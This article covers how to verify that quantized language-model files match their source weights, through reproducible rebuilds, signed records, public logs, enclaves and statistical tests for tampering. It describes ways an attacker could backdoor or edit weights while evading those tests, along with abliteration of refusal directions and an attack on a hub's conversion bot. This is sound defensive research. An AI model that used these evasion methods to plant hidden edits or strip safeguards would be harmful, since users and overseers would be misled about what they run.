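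The recomputed matrix can still be used to check the published one. If the two agree to within a few thousandths of a percent in every entry, the published matrix very probably came from the text that the repackager named. Large discrepancies in a few entries would need an explanation, because someone may have adjusted the matrix to influence how particular weights were rounded. Close agreement doesn't prove that the matrix is unaltered, since a small enough adjustment could look like an ordinary difference.

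### Rebuilding Ollama's files from the developers' weights

Patodiya's rebuilds cover every step from the developer's checkpoint to the quantized file. She downloaded the original releases of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini at fixed revisions, converted them to GGUF and quantized them on a CPU. She didn't know exactly how Ollama had made its versions, but their metadata contained no entries for an importance matrix, so she didn't use one.

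For the four failing Qwen files, all 434 tensors matched at every quantization level. The remaining failing file, a 2-bit version of Phi-3.5-mini, didn't match at first because llama.cpp had changed its default rules since Ollama made the file. It now stored the 32 combined attention tensors in Q3_K, while Ollama's file had them in Q2_K. After Patodiya set those tensors back to Q2_K, all 197 tensors matched.

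Patodiya's rebuild matched Ollama's files even though she had no record of Ollama's compiler or processor and probably used a newer version of llama.cpp. The files needed no importance matrix, the hardest input to recover. The match is also strong evidence that Ollama hadn't used a matrix without recording it, because an uncalibrated rebuild would then almost certainly not have matched.

Patodiya got the same result for four low-bit versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which matched in all 338 tensors. The 0.5B model's rows contain 896 weights, which don't divide evenly into superblocks of 256, so the quantizer has to use other formats for many of its matrices. For these, the version of the software behind Ollama's files used IQ4_NL, while the version behind Patodiya's rebuilds used Q4_0. A checker who saw only that the tensors differed might suspect tampering.

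Checkers can't rebuild some files because the original checkpoint isn't freely available. Two of the seven failing files in Patodiya's study were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, whose checkpoint is available only to users who accept a license. She didn't rebuild them, so the cause of their failure remains unknown. Patodiya has released her rebuild and comparison scripts in a tool called quantcheck, which other checkers can adapt.

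The developer who proposed the contraction fix also made ggufpacker, another tool, which lets a publisher package the inputs to a quantization so that others can regenerate the file. It also publishes records of successful rebuilds on different machines. According to Liu and Tsai, files made with the fix regenerate exactly.

Files made without it are harder to rebuild. ggufpacker can regenerate Q8_0 versions exactly, but most k-quants need a correction, which is a stored list of the differences between the regenerated file and the published one. ggufpacker rightly doesn't certify files that need one as reproducible. A correction can turn any file into any other file of the same size, so it would restore the published version even if the publisher had lied about how it was made.

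### GPTQ and AWQ files

All of these rebuilds used llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU even when compiled with graphics card support. GPTQ and AWQ tools normally run on the graphics card. Liu and Tsai left these tools out of their trial and suggest that files made with them may have no single correct output to compare with.

The available evidence on GPTQ comes from *SHq* (Helcig, Killian and Alistarh, 2026), which addressed a different question, comparing sets of grid values for low-bit formats on models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Repeating a run with the same code, inputs and type of graphics card gave bit-identical results. Running GPTQ on another type of card produced a different quantization, and so did changing the number of columns processed per batch, even though this only alters the order in which GPTQ adds the same numbers.

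GPTQ compensates for the error in each column by adjusting the columns it has not yet quantized, so a single weight that rounds differently affects how later weights are rounded. In Helcig and colleagues' setup, each layer's calibration also used the outputs of the layers already quantized, so a difference early in the model could spread through the rest of it.

The resulting models were close but not equal in quality. For a 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the predicted next-token probabilities diverged from the original model's by 81.46 thousandths of a nat (a unit of information) when the version was made on an L40S card, and by 83.66 when it was made on an RTX A6000. The paper treats differences below about 3%, such as this one, as ordinary variation between GPTQ runs.

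A checker with the same type of card, the same software and the exact calibration text might therefore reproduce a GPTQ file. But Helcig and colleagues used their own number formats and didn't try to rebuild files that other people had published. How often this would work for popular GPTQ repositories is unknown.

Even less is known about AWQ, which chooses its scaling factors by testing several candidates and measuring the error in each layer's output. In principle, small numerical differences between graphics cards could change which candidate is chosen, as they do in the k-quant search. How often that happens and how many weights it would change are unknown.

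Existing results on repeatability mostly concern running quantized files rather than making them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B with the hardware and software held fixed. The AWQ version gave bit-identical outputs each time, but the GPTQ version did so with only one of two sets of GPU routines. A checker can therefore have a file that runs repeatably on a given machine but no way to reproduce its weights.

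## Signed records, independent rebuilders and partial checks

Most people who download a quantized model will never rebuild it, because they would need the full original, the right compiler and, often, several attempts. They could still benefit if someone else rebuilt the file and published the result in a form they had reason to trust.

### What a signature establishes

A publisher signs a file by combining its hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

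*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for model publishers to sign releases. A signature file, stored separately from the model, lists the hash of every file in the release. One signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if the weights, tokenizer or configuration files change.

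Publishers can sign with a company certificate, their own key, or Sigstore, a free signing service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key if they choose Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity through an ordinary login and gets a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry there.

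Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example shown there is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published those files and that nobody has altered them since. To establish that the weights equal Meta's, a checker would still have to compare the tensors.

Signatures on an original release and on a repackager's 4-bit version don't show that the second was made from the first. A user can verify both signatures even if the repackager altered the weights in between. Listing both files under one signature wouldn't help, because a user can't tell from two hashes whether one file was computed from the other.

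Some proposals record the connection between the source weights and the quantized file. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signed statements for each stage of a model's life, including quantization. The August version records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, but Liu and Tsai point out that it doesn't require the importance matrix. The program's hash also identifies the quantizer without showing how to build an equivalent on a different machine. An outsider may therefore be unable to test the repackager's signed statement.

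### A record that others can test

Liu and Tsai propose an arrangement in which the repackager signs everything needed to repeat the work.

1. The repackager quantizes the model and writes a record that ties the resulting file to all the inputs a rebuild needs, identifying the original weights and the importance matrix by their hashes. The repackager signs this record and publishes it, along with any inputs that aren't already public.
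2. Independent rebuilders download the inputs, check them against the record, run the quantizer and compare the result with the published file.
3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or a mismatch and adds it to a public log.
4. A user computes the hash of the downloaded file, finds the reports for that hash and reads them.

The user's part takes a minute or two. Looking up the hash rather than the model's name matters because a repackager can replace a file after the rebuilders have approved it.

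The log has to be append-only so that nobody can remove a mismatch report unnoticed. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single root hash remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a report is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies 20 hashes, which the user combines with the report's own hash to recompute the root.

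A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show some users the one without the mismatch. Each version would be internally consistent, so users could detect the split only by comparing the roots they receive. Google, which helped develop the model-signing library, argues that a public log makes such split views impossible, but that is true only if people make this comparison.

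If an honest conversion has only one possible result, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file. But a user may not know which rebuilder is honest. Ten reports of a match could all come from accounts that the repackager controls, and a lone mismatch could come from a rebuilder's mistake. A skeptic can settle the question by rebuilding the file, since the signed record contains everything needed to do so, but not by counting reports. Ordinary users would still have to decide whose reports to rely on, and a file with no reports is unchecked.

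A match still doesn't show that the repackager's importance matrix was benign. But the signature prevents the repackager from later claiming to have used a different one, which helps anyone who investigates the file.

Most of the necessary tools already exist. Sigstore runs a suitable log, software developers have formats for signed build records, and ggufpacker can regenerate files made with the contraction fix. Liu and Tsai list what the record must contain for GGUF files. Someone would still have to persuade repackagers to publish these records and find volunteers to rebuild the files.

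### How this compares with Debian

Users of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, face a similar problem. They can read the source code, but they run binaries that someone else compiled. The reproducible-builds movement set out to make compilation repeatable, so that anyone could compile the source again and compare the result with the published binary.

After a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in Debian's "bookworm" release for x86-64 computers pass the project's tests, according to figures that Liu and Tsai cite. Each test compiles a package twice, in deliberately different environments, and compares the resulting bytes. The percentage measures how many packages people could check by rebuilding, not how many they have checked against the copies users install. It also isn't directly comparable with the figure of zero out of 198 for GGUF repositories, which measures what publishers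 disclose.

Debian's developers deal with differences between builds in three ways. They remove irrelevant differences, such as timestamps, folder names and file order, make the result independent of the environment where possible, and record the rest of the environment in a `.buildinfo` file. The first method does little for quantized models, because most of the variation is in the weights. The second corresponds to the contraction fix, and the third to the signed record.

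Debian contains thousands of programs with their own build procedures, whereas llama.cpp's quantization code produces most GGUF files. One change to that code's default settings would therefore make many future files easier to reproduce.

### Checking only part of a file

A checker can save work on a k-quant file by rebuilding only a random sample of its superblocks, because the quantizer handles each superblock separately. The repackager first publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the superblocks. This commits the repackager to the file's contents before anyone reveals which superblocks they will check.

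Suppose the file has N superblocks, m of them altered, and the checker picks k at random. The first pick misses the altered ones with probability (N − m)/N. If it does, the second misses them with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

P(miss) = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

None of the k factors is larger than 1 − m/N, and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). Therefore

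P(miss) ≤ (1 − m/N)^k ≤ e^(−km/N)

and the checker catches the change with probability at least 1 − e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance, e^(−km/N) must be 0.05, which gives k = ln(20) × N/m, or about 3N/m.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If someone altered 100 of them, the checker needs to check about 3 × 27,000,000/100 = 810,000 superblocks, or 3% of the file. The formula slightly overstates the number needed, especially when the sample is a large part of the file. The table gives more exact values for the same model.

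| Altered superblocks | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,090 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 80,800 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 797,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 6,990,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 25,650,000 | 95% |

Sampling works well for honest mistakes. If the repackager used the wrong revision, nearly every superblock will differ, and a handful of checks will reveal it. An attacker, however, can alter very few superblocks. In one test, Liu and Tsai changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's most likely next word by editing a single row of its embedding matrix. That row occupies six of roughly six million superblocks, so a checker would have to examine about 39% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

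The savings are also smaller than they look. A checker who doesn't have the quantized file needs about 25 hashes to verify that each sampled superblock belongs to it. At 32 bytes per hash, 810,000 checks require about 0.65 GB of hashes, although combining the proofs would reduce this. The checker must also confirm that the corresponding original weights are genuine. If the developer published only ordinary file hashes, the checker has to download the entire original to do this, about 14 GB for this model. A full rebuild then requires little more than processor time, and it catches every change. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend full rebuilds wherever the result is reproducible.

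### Conversion by the hub itself

Hugging Face already stores the originals, so it could convert them itself and publish the results under its own name. Users could then rely on one well-known converter instead of hundreds of accounts. But Hugging Face would still be an intermediary, as a 2024 demonstration showed.

Hugging Face runs a service that converts older PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. Files in the older format can contain code that runs when a program loads them, and safetensors removes that danger. Anyone can ask the service to convert a public repository. An official bot then proposes the converted file to the repository's owner, who can accept or ignore it.

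In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported that the converter loaded these checkpoints without protection, so code hidden in a specially prepared model could run on the service. An attacker could then have taken the bot's credentials and, posing as the bot, proposed altered weights to any repository. Tests on an imitation of the service also showed that injected code could remain active and affect later users' conversions.

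The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The researchers stopped once they had confirmed the weakness. They didn't take the bot's credentials, and they found no sign that anyone had compromised the Google model they looked at. The danger wasn't entirely new, because Trail of Bits had flagged the PyTorch conversion program a year earlier in its review of safetensors.

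Hugging Face was still running the service in March 2026 but had since changed how it loads files. The code at that time used a restricted mode designed to accept tensors but not arbitrary code. After each conversion, the program also reloaded the new file and required every tensor to equal its source.

That comparison catches ordinary bugs but offers little protection if an attacker controls the service, because the attacker can disable the comparison. HiddenLayer's test model had already bypassed a different check, which compared file sizes. Any user can run the comparison on another machine, where it is more useful, because conversion to safetensors is lossless.

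Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a similar flaw in another converter, where a malicious checkpoint could run code on the computer of anyone who converted it. Independent rebuilders face the same risk, so they should convert unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

An attacker might also get into the hub another way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a July intrusion into its production systems, although the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could need to trust a hub that converts models less if it published the same signed records as any other repackager and let outsiders rebuild its files.

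### Hardware that vouches for a conversion

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the computer's owner can't tamper with. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. *Kettle* (2026) compiles software in an enclave and produces signed evidence covering the build's environment, inputs and output. Users check the signature and the hashes instead of repeating the build.

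*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to quantization as one step of a protocol for testing AI models. The enclave starts from a known software image and proves this to the model's owner, who then sends the original weights. The enclave quantizes them, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement links the two hashes, whereas an ordinary signature doesn't link a copy to its original.

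Their prototype ran tests on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in an Amazon enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on a graphics card. The enclave's lack of a graphics card should matter much less for making a GGUF file than for running the model, because llama.cpp's quantizer uses the CPU anyway.

Users have to trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's isolation, which researchers have broken on several designs. They also need a reason to trust the program inside, because an enclave can prove that a particular quantizer ran on particular inputs but not that the quantizer is correct. *Kettle* addresses part of this problem by making its own program reproducible, so that outsiders can confirm which source code it came from.

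The statement must also describe the actual output file. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that an attacker might replace the weights after the enclave has measured them, or divert the program so that its output comes from something else. Its proposed system therefore has to detect whether any other code wrote to the output.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same step on several vendors' hardware, so that users can choose which to trust. For a secret model, each additional system is another place where the weights could leak. Open weights are already public, so repackagers could do this without that risk.

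Attestation is most useful for GPTQ and AWQ files, which another machine may not be able to reproduce. But the enclave has to make the file itself, so a repackager can't get an attestation for an existing file.

### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a repackager could prove the conversion correct without special hardware by publishing a succinct cryptographic proof, which lets someone confirm the result of a long computation without repeating it. Users then wouldn't have to download the original model or rebuild the converted one. Many of these proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they hide the inputs, though open models don't need that secrecy.

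No published proof appears to cover the quantization of a whole language model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) studies proofs for already quantized models. These proofs show that a given model produced a given output, but not how the repackager made the weights.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) comes closer to the required calculation. Its proofs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) show that the prover rounded individual values correctly, with each remainder no more than half a step. A proof for a k-quant would also need to cover the search for scales and minimums. Otherwise, a dishonest repackager could choose unusual scales and round every weight correctly to the wrong grid.

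The closest parallel in ordinary software is zero-knowledge compilation, which proves that a specific compiler turned a given source program into a given binary (*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, 2026).

The time needed to generate a proof is likely to be the main obstacle. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites proofs of training for logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. At that ratio, proving a ten-minute quantization would take about four days to a month. The real figure could be quite different because the k-quant search uses floating-point arithmetic. These proof systems work with whole numbers and have to imitate each rounding step. A repackager would need to generate the proof only once per file, however many people downloaded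 it.

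## Telling a deliberate edit from quantization error in the weights

Sometimes no rebuild matches the copy exactly. The repackager may not have published the importance matrix, or may have used a compiler the checker can't identify. The checker then has to judge whether ordinary rounding could explain the size and pattern of the differences.

### Comparing with the original or with an approximate rebuild

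Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights leaves the residual, which contains all the rounding error plus any edit. Subtracting the weights of the checker's own imperfect rebuild instead removes most of the rounding error, because the copy and the rebuild were rounded from the same original weights in nearly the same way.

Suppose someone takes an unedited Q4_K file and moves one weight in a thousand by a whole step, each in a random direction. The average squared residual rises by 1.2%, from 0.0833 to 0.0843 squared steps, but a different importance matrix could cause the same increase. The edits are much easier to see when the file is compared with a close rebuild. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting changed 0.22% of Q4_K_M weights, but these differences are typically about a twentieth the size of a one-step edit.

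This advantage depends on a close rebuild. If the checker has the published importance matrix and only the compiler differs, nearly all the rounding errors cancel. Without the matrix, unedited files can differ by up to about one quantization step in many weights, so the rebuild is a much less sensitive reference.

The table lists five tests and the changes each one finds best.

| Test | Compare the copy with | Finds best |
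|---|---|---|
| Does each weight have the nearest value on its grid? | the original | altered codes, even if the changes are small |
| How many weights differ by more than a set amount? | a rebuild | many scattered edits |
| What is the largest difference? | a rebuild | a few large edits |
| Do a few layers differ more than the rest? | either | edits to facts, abliteration |
| What are the largest singular values of the difference? | either | small changes that follow one pattern across a matrix |

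### Checking each weight against its own grid

The k-quant procedure ends by rounding each original weight to the nearest value on its stored grid. A checker can therefore read the scales and minimums from the copy, repeat that rounding on the original weights and compare the codes. The checker doesn't need the importance matrix or the compiler, because they influence which grid the quantizer chooses but not which value on it is nearest.

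In the earlier example block, the scale was 0.008 and the minimum −0.062, so a weight of 0.017 got code 10. If the copy has code 9 for that weight, the recovered value is 0.010 and the error is 0.875 of a step. Rounding to the nearest value would not have produced that code, because it gives an error of at most half a step within the grid. Weights beyond the ends of the grid can have larger errors, but these aren't evidence of an edit if the weights have the lowest or highest code, as expected. Floating-point differences can change the code only for weights almost exactly halfway between two grid values.

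The test also finds edits made before quantizing. If an attacker shifts every weight in a matrix by a hundredth of a step and then quantizes it correctly, about 1% of the weights cross a halfway point between two codes and get codes that are wrong for the original. Backdoors made by choosing which way to round individual weights also leave wrong codes, at least in formats that always round to the nearest value.

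The test doesn't check the stored scales and minimums, so a dishonest repackager could pass it by choosing unusual ones and then rounding every weight correctly. The checker should also compare the scales and minimums with those in a rebuild. GPTQ files don't follow the nearest-value rule, and AWQ files follow it only after the checker removes the scaling factors. There don't seem to be published false-alarm rates for this test, so it makes sense to try it first on a file the checker quantized themselves.

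### Counting the differences from a rebuild

Liu and Tsai measured how well a checker can detect edits from the sizes of the differences alone. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor and calculated three statistics:

- the share of weights in each tensor that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations
- the same share for the whole model
- the largest difference anywhere in the model

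The experiment simulated tampering by moving randomly chosen weights by one step in an honest build of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from one environment. It then compared the result with a reference build from another environment. The detection floor is the smallest share of edited weights at which the first statistic ranked a tampered tensor above an honest one at least 99% of the time, in each of five trials. The table shows the floors when the two builds differed only in floating-point contraction.

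| Format | Honest differences above 0.1 (median tensor) | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.018% of weights | 0.02% of weights |
| Q5_K | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | at most 0.002% | 0.05% |
| IQ4_XS | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |

Q5_K has a lower floor than Q4_K because its unedited builds differ less. Q6_K has a higher floor because its steps are so small that most one-step edits fall below the 0.1 limit.

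Other pairs of environments differed more. The honest share for Q4_K rose to 0.034% with an importance matrix, and to between 0.13% and 0.19% when one of the builds used x86-specific instructions. The floor for a single Q4_K tensor rose with it, to as much as 0.1%.

A checker who doesn't know the repackager's environment has to allow for all of these possibilities. Liu and Tsai set the limit for the whole model at 0.19%, the largest value among five pairs of honest builds. With that limit, they detected every tampered model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed. The smallest detectable edit therefore ranges from about 0.02% of Q4_K weights in a known environment to 0.2% in an unknown one.

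The 1.5B model has 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K, so about two million scattered one-step edits could go undetected below the 0.2% floor. That number falls to about 200,000 if the checker knows which two environments to compare but can't reproduce the repackager's build exactly. With an exact rebuild, the checker could detect even a single edit.

None of Liu and Tsai's rebuilds matched bartowski's Q4_K_M version of this model, but these statistics are still useful for checking it. Only 0.13% of its weights differed from their rebuild by more than 0.1 standard deviations, about the same share as between two unedited builds made on different processors. Liu and Tsai had not used this file to set the limit.

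Counting differences doesn't help detect a few large edits, but the size of the largest difference can. Between honest Q4_K builds, it never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving one weight to the farthest value its grid allows produced a difference of at least 2.40. The gap is narrow, and the 2.36 figure comes from only a few builds of one model family, so a checker shouldn't treat it as a universal limit.

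### Edits that evade these statistics

Liu and Tsai also tried changes an attacker might design to avoid detection. They multiplied all the Q4_K superblock scales by the same factor, which moves many weights by much less than a quantization step.

| Increase in scales | Increase in perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.29% | evaded all three statistics |
| 1% | 0.98% | borderline in single tensors, evaded the other two |
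| 2% | above one million in absolute terms | detected |

In this experiment, the statistics detected the change that wrecked the model and missed only changes that did little harm. But the experiment covered only uniform changes, and an attacker could choose each block's scale separately.

An attacker could also pick weights in blocks with small scales, where one step changes a weight only slightly. In the 1.5B model, 0.43% of the Q4_K weights, or about 4.7 million, can move by one step without exceeding the 0.1 limit. Liu and Tsai could edit all of them without triggering any of the three statistics. The total change was four to eight times smaller than from editing the same number of randomly chosen weights, so these edits give an attacker less influence over the model.

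A small edit can have a larger effect if it is targeted. Liu and Tsai chose edits for their effect on one answer, and changed the model's most likely next word on two of three prompts. None of the three statistics detected the edits. Counting differences measures how many weights changed and by how much, but the effect on an answer also depends on which weights changed and in which direction.

Comparing each code with the original weight and the stored grid should still expose the hidden one-step edits, because the test doesn't depend on step size. It would not catch an attacker who gets the same effect by choosing the scales and minimums and then rounding correctly. Detecting that requires rebuilding the quantized model closely enough to know which scales quantization would have produced without tampering.

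### Finding a pattern too faint to see in single weights

Some edits change every weight in a matrix slightly, but in a coordinated way. In a rank-one edit, every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model, works this way. It represents the subject of the fact as an input vector k and calculates an output v that will make the model give the new answer. It then adds

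Δ = (v − Wk) × kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

to a weight matrix W, where C describes how the matrix's inputs usually vary together. Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives exactly v.

Abliteration usually makes rank-one changes as well. It identifies a direction associated with refusals and removes it from the outputs of many matrices.

Singular values can reveal such a pattern. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. A rank-one edit has only one nonzero singular value, its strength, which equals the square root of the sum of the edit's squared entries. In an m × n matrix, a rank-one edit that changes each weight by δ has strength δ√(mn).

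Independent rounding errors partly cancel when the matrix multiplies a vector. If they have standard deviation σ, their largest singular value is about

σ(√m + √n)

As Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved for large random matrices, a rank-one edit moves the largest singular value above this noise level only if its strength s exceeds

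σ(mn)^(1/4)

Above that threshold, the largest singular value of the edit and noise combined is about

√((s² + σ²m)(s² + σ²n)) / s

In a 4096 × 4096 Q4_K matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a typical step is 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.0054. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of 0.0054/√12 = 0.00156. The largest singular value of this noise is about 0.00156 × 2√4096 = 0.20, and an edit becomes visible when its own largest singular value exceeds 0.00156 × √4096 = 0.10.

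| Strength of edit | Typical change per weight | Largest singular value | Match with the edit's true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.005 steps | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.006 steps | 0.205 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.009 steps | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.018 steps | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 1.28 | 0.058 steps | 1.29 | nearly 1 |

The last column is the cosine of the angle between the direction the checker finds and the direction of the edit, so 1 means the two directions are the same. At a strength of 0.20, the edit changes a typical weight by less than a hundredth of a step, but it raises the largest singular value by 25%. Random variation changes that value by well under 1% in a matrix of this size.

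Rounding doesn't erase such a small edit. Most weights keep the same code, but those close to a halfway point move to a neighboring one, more often in the direction of the edit than against it. Across 16.8 million weights, these small biases add up.

The last row of the table corresponds to removing one typical direction from the matrix's outputs. The direction's contribution has a strength of about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28, more than twelve times the visible minimum. Ordinary abliteration should therefore be obvious in a 4-bit file, even though it changes each weight by about a seventeenth of a step.

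Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived a singular-value cut-off of 2.309σ√n for a square matrix. They designed it to recover a hidden matrix from noise rather than to detect tampering, but it is also a practical, cautious cut-off for this test. In this case it is 0.23, and an edit produces a singular value above that once its strength passes about 0.17. If σ is unknown, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median singular value.

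A checker who suspects a change to a particular fact can detect a weaker edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that the subject's vector k and the matrix C determine the direction of every row of a ROME edit. The checker can calculate that direction with the original model and multiply the residual by it. In the example, noise alone produces a vector of length 0.100, give or take 0.001. An edit of strength 0.035 would increase the length to about 0.106, which is enough to notice. That strength is roughly a third of what would be needed if the checker had no particular fact in mind.

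An edit below the threshold is also limited in what it can do. For an input of length one, an edit of strength 0.10 changes this matrix's output by at most 0.10, about as much as rounding does. But an attacker can choose a direction that affects the answer, while rounding errors point in arbitrary directions. An attacker could also spread the change over several layers and keep each part below the threshold.

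### Where rounding error breaks the assumptions

The formulas assume that the errors are independent and equally large everywhere. Real quantization error isn't:

- **Steps vary.** A row of unusually large weights has larger steps. If the steps in one row of the example were ten times the usual size, that row's errors alone would produce a singular value of about 1.0, five times the expected noise. The checker can reduce this effect by dividing each row and column by its typical error. A rank-one edit remains rank-one after this adjustment.
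- **Importance matrices shift the errors.** Columns with small inputs get larger ones.
- **Weights beyond the grid lose magnitude.** Their errors depend on the weights themselves. If these weights share rows or columns, their errors form a pattern. This matters more at 2 or 3 bits, because the grids are so coarse.
- **GPTQ links the columns.** Its adjustments make the errors in different columns correlated.

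*ScreeNOT* (2020) shows that Gavish and Donoho's simple cut-off no longer applies when noise is correlated, and derives a more general one. For quantized files, it is easier to sample the noise directly. The checker can quantize the original with the same type map as the copy being checked, then compute the singular values of the residual for each tensor. A row of large weights will appear in both this residual and the copy's, but an edit will appear only in the copy's.

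If the rebuild is close, the checker can also compute the singular values of the difference between the copy and the rebuild. Most of the patterned rounding error cancels, so a weaker edit can stand out.

### How large measured edits are

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, measured the size of 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. With the original ROME software, some edits were far larger than the rest, and such edits could make the model repeat a single word. They traced the problem to an inconsistency in the code, and edits made with their corrected version were orders of magnitude smaller. They report each edit's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the number of weights, mostly in plots, so they give no typical size to compare with rounding noise.

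*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It splits edited matrices into rank-one components and compares each with the ROME edit. In GPT2-XL, the component with the largest singular value had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over the top few components.

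To dominate a matrix in this way, a single edit has to be about as strong as the matrix's largest existing components. In the 4096 × 4096 example, the original matrix's largest singular value must be at least 1.28, so an edit of similar strength would be far above the rounding noise. A standard ROME edit is therefore likely to show up in a 4-bit copy. The evidence is weaker for newer models, and an attacker could design a smaller edit.

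Editing many facts leaves a larger trace in a few layers. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that after thousands of edits to Llama 3 8B, the norms of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold with the editing method MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Both methods edit layers 4 to 8, and the matrices in the other layers had not changed. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the edited matrix's norm rose with the number of edits for every method it tested.

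A single edit hardly affects a matrix's norm. In the example matrix, an edit of strength 1.28 would typically raise the norm from 81.92 to 81.93. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) studies edits that rotate the matrix, which don't raise its norm at all. A rotated matrix can still differ greatly from the original, so checkers should measure the norm of the difference rather than compare the norms of the two matrices.

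To find edited layers in a quantized copy, the checker can measure each tensor's mean squared error, in units of quantization steps, and compare it with the error for the same tensor in an unedited quantization. Removing one typical direction from the example matrix would raise this error by about 4%. An increase of that size only in the matrices that write each layer's output would be hard to explain as rounding.

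### What researchers can read from weight differences

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted base models' weights from those of fine-tuned models and took the directions with the largest singular values. They monitored the strength of the models' internal activity along these directions. For models with hidden triggers, the method flagged 93 to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

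*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translated such directions into words. Its best method put a word describing the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and a real checker would have to recognize it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

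Attackers can defeat these methods. When Khilar trained backdoors to keep the detection score low, the method no longer identified the trigger, and the backdoors still worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from their weight-based method by rearranging a model's internal units. It is easier to check only whether a copy is faithful. Rearranging the units would put weights in the wrong positions throughout the affected matrices, so the copy would fail a comparison with the original.

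The checker needs several tests because a single test can miss very sparse changes. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of a model's parameters. This barely affected the model's next-token probabilities on eight test prompts but left a large outlier in the difference between the edited and original weights. A test based on singular values flagged only one of the two altered tensors.

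Telling a deliberate edit from quantization error is much harder without the original model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes looking for unusual weight distributions and singular values in the suspect model alone. Youssef and colleagues removed the largest components from matrices and counted how often the model's predictions changed. Across 16 versions of each matrix, edited Llama 3 models gave an average of 1.84 different predictions and unedited ones gave 1.36. This difference is far less informative than subtracting the original weights.

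### What a clean result supports

A copy that passes these tests very probably came from the stated original weights. The tests should detect a wrong revision, ordinary fine-tuning, abliteration or a standard ROME edit. For scattered one-step edits, the checker can also give a limit on their extent, such as 0.2% of the weights when the build environment is unknown.

A file that passes these tests could still contain a small, targeted edit, particularly if the attacker knew which tests the checker would use and made the edit by changing the quantization scales. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than an exact rebuild that nobody changed the file.

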